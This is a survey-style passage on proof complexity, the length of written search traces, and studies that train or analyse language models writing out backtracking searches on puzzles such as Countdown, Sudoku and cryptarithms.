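A solution is always short because it needs only one value per variable, but showing that no solution exists can take much longer. Buss and Nordström (2019), in *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, point out that a lucky solver could go straight to a solution, so most of what mathematicians can prove about length concerns problems without one. These results still matter for solvable puzzles, because a single wrong choice, such as X = 1, leaves a subproblem with no solution. A solver that backtracks only at dead ends has to rule out that whole subproblem before it can change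 the choice.

### Proofs in the shape of a search

Researchers usually study proof length on SAT problems, in which each variable is true or false and each constraint is a clause, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The most important proof system for SAT solvers is resolution, whose single rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A resolution proof that a problem has no solution ends with a clause that has no alternatives.

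Once X is 1, P, Q and R are each 2 or 3, so "P is not 2" means the same as "P = 3". The following proof shows that this case is impossible.

| Line | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | P = 2 or Q = 2; P = 3 or Q = 3 | P ≠ Q |
| 3, 4 | Q = 2 or R = 2; Q = 3 or R = 3 | Q ≠ R |
| 5, 6 | P = 2 or R = 2; P = 3 or R = 3 | P ≠ R |
| 7 | P = 2 or R = 3 | lines 1 and 4 |
| 8 | P = 2 | lines 5 and 7 |
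| 9 | P = 3 or R = 2 | lines 2 and 3 |
| 10 | P = 3 | lines 6 and 9 |
| 11 | contradiction | lines 8 and 10 |

*Introduction to Proof Complexity* (Beyersdorff, 2026) uses the same proof to show that two colours are not enough to give each corner of a triangle a different colour. The dead end at P = 3 establishes line 8, and the dead end at P = 2 establishes line 10.

Any backtracking search that finds no solution can be converted into such a proof. The conversion labels each dead end with a clause that the current assignment breaks. Where both values of a variable have failed, it uses the resolution rule to combine the clauses from the two branches and eliminate the variable. If one of those clauses doesn't mention the variable, the conversion keeps that clause and discards the other branch. At the root, no variables are left, so the clause is empty. Each clause is used only at the node directly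 above it, so the proof is a tree.

Buss and Nordström state that a search with S nodes yields a tree-shaped proof with at most S clauses. The proof can be shorter than the search. For example, the clause derived under U = 1 doesn't mention U, so the proof leaves out everything the search did under U = 2. But the search always has at least as many nodes as the shortest tree-shaped proof has clauses. A lower bound on the size of these proofs is therefore a lower bound on the size of the complete history of any backtracking search that does not learn from its failures, whatever order it tries the variables in.

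### Pigeons and holes

The puzzle's X = 1 case is a small example of the pigeonhole principle, by which n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each hole takes only one. P, Q and R are the pigeons, and the values 2 and 3 are the holes. The standard SAT version has a variable for each pair of pigeon and hole, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the principle has at least 2^Ω(n) clauses, where the exponent Ω(n) grows at least in proportion to n.

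For tree-shaped proofs, Beyersdorff gives a short argument based on a game by Pudlák and Impagliazzo. Two players, Prover and Delayer, walk down the search tree from the root. At each node, the search branches on whether a certain pigeon is in a certain hole. Delayer either answers or scores a point by letting Prover choose. When given the choice, Prover takes the branch with the smaller subtree, which contains at most half of the remaining nodes. If Delayer can always score n points, the tree must have at least 2ⁿ nodes.

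Delayer can do this by answering "no" whenever the hole already has a pigeon and letting Prover choose otherwise. No hole ever receives two pigeons, so the game can end only when some pigeon has no hole left. For each of the n holes, either Prover kept this pigeon out or Prover had already put another pigeon there. Either choice earned Delayer a point, so Delayer scores at least n.

With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, the search tree has more than a million nodes, so readers can test a trace by its length. If a language model writes two pages of attempts at this problem and concludes that it has tried every case, those pages cannot be a complete record of a case-by-case search. The model either had another reason for its conclusion or never established it.

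One such reason is counting, which resolution does badly. Cutting planes, a proof system that works with inequalities between whole numbers, has proofs of the pigeonhole principle whose length is only polynomial in n. In the puzzle, write p, q and r for 1 if P, Q or R is 2, and for 0 otherwise. Because no two of the variables can both be 2,

p + q ≤ 1, q + r ≤ 1, p + r ≤ 1.

Adding these gives 2(p + q + r) ≤ 3. Because p + q + r is a whole number, we can divide by 2 and round down to get p + q + r ≤ 1. So at most one of the three variables is 2. By the same argument, at most one is 3, so these two values account for at most two of the three variables.

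Haken's bound therefore applies to a method of reasoning rather than to the problem itself. A stronger method shortens the record, as the all-different rule does in constraint propagation.

### Using a result more than once

A tree-shaped proof has to derive a clause again for each use, whereas in general resolution any later step can reuse it. Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed in 2004 how much longer this can make a proof. Beyersdorff presents their example, which uses a network of n nodes, each with zero or two predecessors. Under the clauses, every starting node has a black or white pebble, a node has a pebble if both its predecessors do, and the final node has none.

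A general proof goes through the network in order and proves once for each node that it has a pebble, so its length is proportional to n. For suitably chosen networks, every tree-shaped proof has at least 2^Ω(n/log n) clauses, because it must repeatedly prove the same facts about earlier nodes.

A general resolution proof can be a numbered list, like the one for the puzzle, in which any line may cite any earlier one, so it doesn't need a branching medium. Append-only text suits this well, because a result such as "X cannot be 1" stays available once the model has written it. The record is shorter if the model reuses that result instead of repeating the work.

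Modern SAT solvers reuse results by storing nogoods as new clauses, which is called clause learning. According to Buss and Nordström, when such a solver reports that there is no solution, there is a general resolution proof of size polynomial in the number of clauses it learned. Learning can therefore avoid the exponential growth caused by the tree shape, but a solver that uses only resolution still needs exponentially many clauses for the pigeonhole principle. These are worst cases, and Buss and Nordström note that solvers routinely handle real problems with hundreds of thousands of variables but fail on some specially built ones with a few hundred.

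In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a computer to determine when the whole numbers from 1 to N can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For N = 7,824, this is possible, and the colouring fits in less than a kilobyte. For N = 7,825, it is impossible, and their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, though a much shorter one may exist. They also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which others can reconstruct the proof. Buss, in *Proof Complexity*, describes their proof format, DRAT, as equal in strength to extended resolution, a much more powerful system than resolution.

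### What a transformer can compute by writing

A transformer that answers without writing any steps is limited by its fixed number of layers. It can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with majority-vote gates. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how written steps extend this range. If the number of steps grows logarithmically with input length, the transformer still cannot solve problems that need more than logarithmic memory. With a linear number of steps, it can recognize any pattern that a finite-state machine can. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to the summary of their result in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

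In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the written tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape. The transformer adds up all the machine's earlier movements to find its position on the tape. It can then look up the last symbol written there and work out the next step. The resulting text is a complete record from which the computation can be reconstructed.

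As with the networks built by hand to search, training may not find these solutions, and the networks are idealized. For instance, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a network whose numbers become more precise as the text gets longer.

Deciding whether a constraint problem has a solution is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Traces of polynomial length are therefore enough for all constraint problems if and only if P = NP. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow lists whether P = NP among the questions that AI has not solved. Cook and Reckhow showed that some proof system has a short proof for every unsolvable SAT problem if and only if NP = coNP, which is also an open question. Haken's bound shows, without any unproved assumption,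 that resolution is not such a system.

Until October 2026, researchers could make a broader claim by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn) on n variables, for some constant c > 0. If this were true, a step-by-step record of any complete method would be exponentially long on some problems, however the method reasoned. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial times

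2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation of the hypothesis. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis no longer have that justification, although some may still be true.

The resolution bounds never depended on ETH. Together with the refutation, they imply that no general method can turn the new algorithms' runs into resolution proofs of similar length, because some families of 3-SAT problems need resolution proofs of length 2^Ω(n). In practice, the refutation doesn't make records any shorter. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

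### One long chain or many short ones

A model that cannot write a long trace could write many short ones and take a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies when this fails. In its task, a graph has two separate parts, and the model must identify which of two target nodes is connected to a starting node. A computer can solve this easily with a depth-first search, which visits each node at most once.

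They proved that a transformer can solve every such problem with one trace of polynomial length, while a vote over polynomially many traces of constant length does hardly better than a coin flip. The second result assumes that TC⁰ does not contain all problems solvable in logarithmic memory, which most theorists believed but nobody had proved at the time. They argue that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate all the short traces and count the votes, so voting adds no new power.

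A further theorem gives an exponential gap between long and short runs in a simplified model of search. The algorithm starts at one node and can look up the neighbours only of nodes it has already discovered. It must cross a chain of d sections, each with a short path of length l and a long one of length 2l, and it cannot tell them apart in advance. The shortest route has length dl, but random choices average 1.5dl. With slightly more than 2dl lookups, an algorithm can almost always succeed. If the budget is a fixed percentage below 1.5dl, the algorithm's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with d, so a vote among such runs needs exponentially many of them to be right two thirds of the time. The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that transformers obey the simplified model.

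They also trained small four-layer transformers on graphs of this kind, with dead ends added. The models learned from three kinds of text, with the same total number of training tokens for each. The table shows how often each model wrote a valid exploration that reached a target in graphs with five sections.

| Text used in training | Success |
|---|---|
| shortest path only | 0.0% |
| path found by a depth-first search, without its detours | 11.2% |
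| every node the search visited, in order | 100% |

The model trained on shortest paths could not identify the short route, so it chose at random at each junction. Its success rate matched the chance of choosing correctly every time, which is 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)) for d sections, or 1 in 768 for five. Each further section divides this chance by four, so the number of short attempts needed for one success grows exponentially with the number of sections.

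The successful model learned from histories rather than solutions. These histories contain no "back" marks, but a reader who has the graph can check that each new node is next to an earlier one. When Mirtaheri and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model in the middle row on its own successful traces, its success on graphs with three sections rose from 21% to 92%, and its traces became longer as it learned to recover from wrong turns.

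Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in three open models with 32 billion parameters. The models needed about a thousand tokens to do better than chance, partly because they first described their general approach. Voting helped only once the individual traces were long enough. The experiments cover only one kind of problem, and the researchers expect the best mix of length and voting to vary between problems.

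The full history is short in these graphs, and leaving part of it out causes serious problems. A backtracking search on the pigeonhole problem, however, has an exponentially long history.

### Length and memory

A depth-first search can run for a very long time while using little memory. The basic procedure that Buss and Nordström describe stores only the current partial assignment, which it changes each time it backtracks. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, there are 420 variables, so it never holds more than 420 values at once, even though it visits over a million nodes.

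An append-only trace has no such limit on its size, because every visited node adds to it and nothing is removed. Even at ten tokens per node, the pigeonhole search would take more than ten million tokens. The computation grows faster than the trace, because an ordinary transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the trace's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

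PENCIL erases finished branches, which can keep the model's working text short, but a complete copy saved for a reader still grows with every node the search visits.

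## Training language models to write out a search

Since 2024, researchers have taught language models to search by having a program solve many puzzles and write out each search as text, then training the model to predict that text one token at a time. PENCIL and LinTree both used this method. The program stores the search tree, but the trained model must work out each new state, judge when a branch is a dead end, and return to the right place without one. Its trace is a good record of a search only if these written steps are valid.

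### Learning from searches that contain mistakes

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 250 million parameters on Countdown problems with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. They ran twelve breadth-first and depth-first search strategies on a total of 500,000 problems and wrote out each search, including dead ends, as training text. Only 57% of these searches found a solution. They trained a second model of the same size on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems, without any search steps.

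The model trained on searches solved 51% of new problems, while the one trained on solutions solved 26%. Most of the search-trained model's steps were valid. It made mistakes in exploring states 0.8% of the time, but averaged about two arithmetic errors per trace. The states it visited did not closely match those of any one strategy in its training data, so a reader could not interpret its text by assuming a known search rule and would have to rely on what the text marks explicitly.

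Such a text can record much of a search. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) used a similar format that gives each node a name. One of its training searches, for the target 16, starts as follows.

| Step in the trace | Numbers left |
|---|---|
| start | 96, 11, 78, 22 |
| 96 − 78 = 18, creating node 0,0 | 11, 22, 18 |
| 22 − 11 = 11, creating node 0,0,0 | 18, 11 |
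| 18 − 11 = 7, which is not 16 | 7 |
| return to node 0,0,0, then 18 + 11 = 29, which is not 16 | 29 |
| return to node 0,0, then 18 − 11 = 7, creating node 0,0,1 | 22, 7 |

Each node's name includes its parent's name, so 0,0,1 is a child of 0,0. The trace also repeats the remaining numbers after each return. A reader can rebuild every state the search visited, but not the branches the program pruned without trying or the scores it used to choose between moves. Gandhi and colleagues left these out on purpose because they thought a model would be more likely to develop its own versions if the text did not prescribe any.

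Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, wrote out a best-first search instead. Their task, ChainSearch, is Countdown with six numbers and targets from 100 to 999. The searches come from a modified version of A*, an algorithm that continues from the open node with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of operations used so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. Since A* jumps between branches, the researchers put its search into a single line by writing BACK and the restored numbers whenever it leaves a branch.

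In one training trace, the goal is to make 202 from 1, 2, 6, 8, 25 and 50. The search calculates 8 × 25 = 200 and goes back to the start. It tries 6 × 25, goes back, tries 6 × 50, and goes back again. Then it repeats 8 × 25 = 200 and adds 2. A* had presumably returned to a branch it had only partly explored, which the trace shows by repeating the calculation, much as a solver can recompute a state it has not stored. A reader who took every BACK to mean a dead end would wrongly conclude that the first 8 × 25 had failed.

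When Nwadike and colleagues trained a model of 3 million parameters directly on these traces, it wrote wrong sums and inconsistent states and repeated itself, although its training loss looked stable. So they first trained it on almost 7 million random explorations, which contained valid moves and returns but did not have to reach the target, and then on about 800,000 A* traces.

| What the researchers checked | After random explorations | After A* traces |
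|---|---|---|
| operation is legal | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| new state matches the operation | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| final answer is correct | 25.2% | 71.1% |

The model could write mostly valid steps before it could search well. But even if 95% of steps are right and errors occur independently, only about 60% of ten-step traces contain no error.

ChainSearch traces do not record why the model backtracks. Nwadike and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal activity, with better than chance accuracy, whether the target was still reachable from the current state. They then tried to improve the search by shifting that activity in the direction associated with success, but this did not work reliably. In one of the better tests, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. The network therefore contains information about dead ends that is missing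 from the text, but it is unclear whether the model uses that information when it backtracks.

### Writing one search or making many attempts

Writing out a search takes a lot of computation, which a model could instead spend on many short attempts. Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal amounts of computation, using models with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. Their backtracking model learned from depth-first searches and writes one long trace. Their direct model learned only from the solutions those searches found. It makes many separate attempts and succeeds if any is right.

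The direct model did better on four-number Countdown at every budget, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudokus, which had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The direct model's score depends on picking out the one correct attempt, which is easy in these games. Choosing among its Countdown attempts by vote instead was about as accurate as making a single attempt.

On Countdown, the backtracking model learned the inefficiency of the depth-first program it imitated. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program, whereas the direct model usually needed fewer than ten attempts on the problems it solved. Larger backtracking models, with up to 144 million parameters, were no more accurate, because the model was already close to the accuracy of the searches it imitated.

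The traces also spelled out work that the model could do without writing it down. Qin and colleagues trained another model on traces that skipped the last step of each attempt. It solved 124 of the 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original, but its traces were a less complete record of its search because they omitted the last calculations it had considered and rejected.

Reinforcement learning made the backtracking model behave less like the depth-first program it had learned from. The model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, although the program had solved only 57% of the problems in the training data. The model's mistakes also matched the program's less closely. The reward checked only the solution, so it did not require the rest of the search to be valid. The direct model's accuracy on a single attempt rose to about 42%, but its attempts became so similar that making more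 of them helped little.

Qin and colleagues think the two games gave different results because their search trees differ in depth. Four-number Countdown takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. To test this, they joined two Countdown problems, so the model had to reach one target before starting on the next. The direct model's lead shrank and sometimes reversed. Filling in ten more cells of each Sudoku reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the results at 17 million were unclear.

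### Broad tasks and deep tasks

Depth had the opposite effect in *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026). The models had to decide whether statements in propositional logic were true. Some answered directly, while others first wrote out a depth-first search for a proof, in which each "backtrack" tag named the state to return to. If every option failed, the statement was false. The models trained on statements whose searches were no longer than the median, and the test used longer ones.

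The title compares the tasks to loaves of bread. Boules are broad, shallow tasks with many different statements and short searches, and baguettes are narrow, deep ones. For each kind of statement, the table shows the accuracy of the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model the researchers could train on it.

| Kind of statement | Shape | Direct answer | Search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| any propositional statement | broad | 79% | 88% |
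| statements using only "if … then" | broad | 35% | 76% |
| whether an item is in a list | narrow | 100% | 97% |
| variants of the pigeonhole principle | narrow, very deep | 83% | 37% |

The size of these gaps depends partly on the mix of true and false statements. In the "if … then" set, 99% of the training statements were true, compared with 14% of the test statements. Giving true and false statements equal weight cuts the gap there from 42 points to between 7 and 11, but the same method still does better in all four rows.

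On the pigeonhole statements, the models that wrote a search gave no answer in 49% of cases. This helps to explain why greater depth favoured written search in one study and direct answers in the other. Qin and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of puzzles as in training, whereas Tong and colleagues required longer searches than their models had seen. Both of Tong and colleagues' methods were highly accurate on statements within the training range. Answering without a search was also harder in Sudoku, where the model has to produce a whole grid, than in the logic task, where it only has to choose between "true" and "false".

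Tong and colleagues also measured validity separately from accuracy. They replayed 100 traces of each kind in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and tested every step, including those in abandoned branches. Among traces with a correct answer, 91% passed for the list problems, 84% for general statements, 63% for pigeonhole statements and 39% for "if … then" statements. On average, the first 74% to 98% of a trace was valid, depending on the kind of statement. These figures come from one trained model for each kind.

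### A search that models failed to learn

*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) reports the most striking failure, on cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols replace the digits in a set of equations. In this version, the operators are also disguised, and the numbers may be written backwards. The solver works out the code from a few complete equations and uses it to answer another. This is a constraint satisfaction problem, because each symbol starts with ten possible digits, no two symbols can share a digit, and every equation must hold.

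Patel's search program answered 71% of the puzzles. Patel wrote out the program's procedure as reasoning traces and used them to train Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Across eleven designs for the traces, the model solved between 1% and 7% of new puzzles. Reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successes did not help. With the same approach, the model scored about 99% or more on four simpler tasks, such as writing Roman numerals.

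To find out what went wrong, Patel audited 7,566 lines from 100 traces. On the lines that eliminate candidates, the arithmetic was correct 97–100% of the time, but the decision to keep or drop the candidate followed from the line's own numbers only 16–57% of the time. In one line, the model is checking whether an operator could mean multiplication. It needs a digit that gives a product ending in 4 when multiplied by 4, and it works through the options:

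| Product | Last digit |
|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 2 |
| 5 × 4 | 0 |
| 6 × 4 | 4 |
| 7 × 4 | 8 |
| 8 × 4 | 2 |
| 9 × 4 | 6 |

The third product matches. But the model writes "none matches" and drops multiplication, which was the right operation.

A reader can see what the model dropped, so the line clearly records an invalid step, as the log of a buggy solver would. If the mistake rules out the correct operation, valid reasoning from that point cannot reach the solution unless the model reconsiders that operation.

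Patel calls this failure "verdict-as-token". In the training traces, the words "none matches" appear only where they are true, so the model can learn where the phrase usually goes without learning to check whether it is true. When it writes its own trace, it uses the phrase whether or not anything matches. When the training traces narrated the backtracking in full, the model instead often repeated earlier attempts, and 64–72% of its traces reached the length limit.

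In another experiment, Patel put some or all of the code in the question and trained the model on each version. With no help, the model solved 3% of the puzzles. With the whole code it solved 57%, so it could do much of the work once it no longer had to search. With half the code it solved only 5% (2 of 42), so even a much smaller search was too hard for it. If half means five of the ten digits, there were only 120 ways to assign the rest, compared with 3.6 million at the start.

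The winning team in the competition that supplied these puzzles instead calculated in advance which digits and operations could produce each pattern of repeated symbols in an equation. They then trained their model to memorize the resulting catalogue of 4,205 patterns. The model recalls the candidates for each equation, starts with the equation that has the fewest, and checks those candidates against the other equations. The team scored 92% across all nine tasks in the competition, compared with about 85% for Patel.

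Patel concludes that models can learn to memorize and verify but not to search. However, the winning model's trace still contains a short depth-first search. The catalogue acts as a stronger propagation rule, removing most possibilities before the search starts. It also makes the trace less informative, because a reader can check each recalled candidate but cannot tell from it whether the list is complete.

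### Whether there was a faithful trace to learn

Patel explains the failure by saying that "no faithful forward chain-of-thought exists to imitate". "Forward" means constraint propagation without backtracking, which solved only 1 of 659 cryptarithms. A solver that checks variables in pairs has no forward trace for the five-variable puzzle either, because it has to try values of X. Yet the table of its eleven assignments is a faithful serial record of the search.

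A cryptarithm solver can likewise log each digit it tries, each contradiction it finds and each time it backtracks, and a model can write this log from left to right. A faithful trace therefore exists, and the experiments test whether a model can learn to produce one.

But such a trace may be too long to use. The competition allowed 7,680 tokens per answer, and Patel's program collects up to 3,000 possible assignments before choosing an answer. At ten tokens each, those assignments alone would take 30,000 tokens. Patel notes that the limit cut off between 1% and 87% of answers, depending on the design, without affecting accuracy. This shows that running out of space was not the main cause of the wrong answers, but not how a model would do if it could learn from complete searches of any length.

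The amount of training is another important difference from the successful studies.

| Study | Task | Written searches used in training | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Countdown, four numbers | 500,000 | 51% |
| Qin and colleagues | Countdown, four numbers | 500,000 | 51% |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Countdown, six numbers | 800,000, after 7 million random explorations | 71% |
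| Patel | cryptarithms | 719 to 3,695 per run | 1–7% |

Even LinTree, which started from a pretrained language model, used 20,000 searches. In Patel's runs, the training loss fell almost to zero while accuracy on new puzzles did not change. This would also happen if the model had memorized a few thousand examples. Patel did not test whether a hundred times as many examples would help.

Patel also trained only an adapter, a limited set of trainable parameters added to a fixed model. This may have restricted what the model could learn, but the adapter had about 880 million parameters, more than any of the Countdown models had in total. Three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, were trained on the same traces and solved 1–4% of the puzzles, so the failure was not unique to Nemotron.

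The evidence from larger models is much weaker. Patel tested two models on 20 puzzles each, without training them on the task. DeepSeek-V3.1, from 2025, solved one, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 24%. Nemotron-Super reached the token limit on every puzzle, so its score of zero is weak evidence about whether it could have finished the search with a higher limit.

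Results on one of Patel's own tasks suggest that a model can learn a search from better examples. The task is to find the logical rule that turns one eight-bit string into another. Training on traces written by hand gave about 5% accuracy, because the traces included the right rule but not the steps for finding it. Training on the model's own successful traces raised accuracy from 53% to 68%. This method needs some successes to start from, and the model had almost none on cryptarithms.

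### Hard Sudokus

In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) trained an 800,000-parameter network to solve hard Sudokus without writing text. The network keeps a table of the digits still possible in each cell (the cell's domain). At each step, it deletes digits it classifies as impossible. If the puzzle is still unsolved, it picks an undecided cell at random and commits to one digit. When it detects a contradiction, it starts again from the original puzzle. It solved 99.999% of 422,786 hard Sudokus and gave a wrong answer 4 times in 1.27 million runs.

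So even a small network can learn to decide reliably what to keep and what to drop. Two features of the training probably helped. The network practised on states it had reached itself, so it met the same kinds of situations in training as in use. Patel's models lacked this match because they imitated a program's traces. Davis and colleagues also penalised deleting a possible digit eight times as heavily as keeping an impossible one.

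This solver would also be easy to trace, because it passes only the table of possible digits from one step to the next. Saving each table would give a complete record of its states. The record would not show why the network deleted each digit, because the deletions come from 16 rounds of internal computation per step.

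## Search trees recovered from reasoning models' text

Models trained on search logs write in a fixed format, so a program can extract the states they record. An ordinary reasoning model writes prose without node names, so readers have to decide which sentences are steps, which are backtracks, and where each backtrack leads. Psychologists had the same difficulty with human speech in the 1960s.

### Problem behavior graphs

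Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied people who thought aloud while solving puzzles and drew each person's search as a problem behavior graph. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, define its nodes as states of knowledge and its branches as the operations a person applies to them. Each return to an earlier state gets a new node, so the graph records the history of the search as well as its shape.

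One of these puzzles is DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The rightmost column gives T = 0 and carries 1. Suppose someone guesses that L is 3. The next column, L + L plus the carried 1, makes R 7. Further left, O + E = O can hold only if E is 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9. But nothing carries into A + A = E, so E must be even. The guess fails, and the graph goes back to the state before the guess.

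People rarely say all of this aloud. Waterman and Newell wrote a program, PAS-I, that builds the graph from a transcript and fills in unspoken steps. It picks out key words, turns them into statements such as "R equals 7", and looks for an operation that could have produced each one. In one made-up example, R = 7 could come from L + L = R with L = 3, or from the leftmost column, D + G = R, with G = 2. PAS-I chooses the explanation that best fits what the person already seems to know.

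PAS-I also infers backtracking. When a new statement contradicts one still in force, the program abandons the earlier statement, the assumption behind it and whatever came after, whether or not the person mentioned going back. If the person overlooked the contradiction and went on believing both statements, the graph would show a return that never happened. Waterman and Newell say they had not yet examined whether other descriptions would fit the same transcript.

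People also leave things out when they think aloud. In *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, Newell and Simon (1964) report no evidence that a chess player considers more than a hundred positions in about fifteen minutes of analysis. They warn that such counts err on the low side because players may not mention every position, but they doubt the true number could be more than double. They also describe progressive deepening, in which a player goes over the same line repeatedly, more carefully and further each time. Repetition in a record of someone's thinking therefore doesn't always mean that they forgot what they had done.

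### Counting phrases and labelling steps

The simplest way to look for backtracking in a model's text is to count phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) did this in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, while training a small model to predict the products of chemical reactions. They call the count a surface measure and use it only to compare conditions. Before training, the model used such phrases in every trace and predicted 1.2% of products correctly. After training on traces from a larger model, it used them in 13% of traces and predicted 31.0% correctly. An instruction to consider alternatives then made the phrases about 2.4 times as frequent but did not improve accuracy.

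Counting phrases can also miss search. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained the small model Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown by reinforcement learning. At first its traces included comments on its attempts, such as that a product was too high. Later they just contained one attempted solution after another until the right one. A phrase count would have shown less checking, although the model was still rejecting attempts.

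Gandhi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, label four behaviours: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Such labels depend on the definitions in the prompt, so rates of backtracking from different studies are hard to compare. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) counts a step as backtracking only if it abandons a failed line and turns to an alternative. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also counts a corrected calculation, but not a minor arithmetic slip. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) describes backtracking as revisiting and correcting earlier reasoning.

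Labels can still be informative within one study. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of Countdown problems and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen had often checked its work and backtracked beforehand, while Llama rarely had. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on example traces containing these behaviours before reinforcement learning, it caught up with Qwen. It did equally well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, but examples filled with placeholder text didn't help. So learning to write in this way is useful even when the searches in the examples fail, and a trace can contain plenty of backtracking and still be a poor search.

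### Extracting a whole tree

Labelling a step as backtracking shows that the model went back, but not where it went back to. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the destination too. Gemini 2.5 Pro first lists the partial solutions in a trace and names each one's parent, which gives a tree. It then lists the moves between nodes in order and labels each as calculation, verification or backtracking. The result resembles a search log with parent pointers, except that Gemini infers the pointers from the text. If the trace says only "try the other value", Gemini has to guess which variable is meant, as a human reader would.

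Zeng and colleagues checked the method on 82 Game of 24 traces whose search trees were known. The extracted trees scored 0.943 for similarity of shape, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.940 for similarity of moves. This check was easier than it sounds because Gemini had written the traces from trees that the researchers gave it, so the prose may have been clearer than a reasoning model's. The score for moves also compares only how often one type of move follows another, so an extractor that sent every return to the wrong node could still get a perfect score for moves. On real traces from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that usually have only one or two routes to a solution, human reviewers judged about 80% of first extractions correct.

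The trees show differences between models that accuracy alone does not. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta were about equally accurate, but DeepSeek-R1 tried more solutions and moved further across the tree between them, while a larger share of Grok's attempts were correct. On the Game of 24, two reasoning models beat the ordinary models they came from by making more attempts, and more varied ones, while their success rate per attempt stayed about the same.

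Zeng and colleagues also used the trees to choose between answers. On the Game of 24, they took three traces per problem and picked the one with the longest average distance between successive attempts. Compared with a majority vote, this raised accuracy from 76% to 82% for QwQ-32B and from 77% to 84% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. In competition mathematics, by contrast, Feng and colleagues found that traces with a smaller share of failed steps were more often right. The two studies used different measures and different tasks. Wide exploration helps in the Game of 24 because a player has to find the right combination by trial and error.

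When a model revises may also matter. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examines 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B on 60 competition problems and distinguishes isolated repairs from bursts of repeated revision. Wrong traces contained more revision and more often had a burst that began late. Eleven other combinations of model and problem set showed the same pattern.

### Is the written search systematic?

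In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) avoid interpreting prose by telling models to write each step in a fixed format that a program can check. They call a search systematic if it makes only permitted moves, reaches a solution, and every state it visits is needed to reach a solution or a dead end. A systematic search can still be inefficient. If returning to an earlier state is a permitted move, the eleven-assignment search of the five-variable puzzle meets this definition even though it repeats dead ends.

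The tested models failed in more basic ways. Some returned to a decision point but restored the wrong state, and others skipped or repeated parts of the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given 12, 13, 2 and 8 in the Game of 24, kept trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, and QwQ-32B repeated one loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to argue that easy tests can hide such faults. Suppose a solution lies d decisions deep, there are m solutions, and the model keeps the branch it needs with probability q at each decision. They put its chance of finding at least one solution at

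1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, this is over 99.9% at depth 10, 57% at depth 50 and 6% at depth 100. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats the solutions as independent, although in a real tree they share branches.

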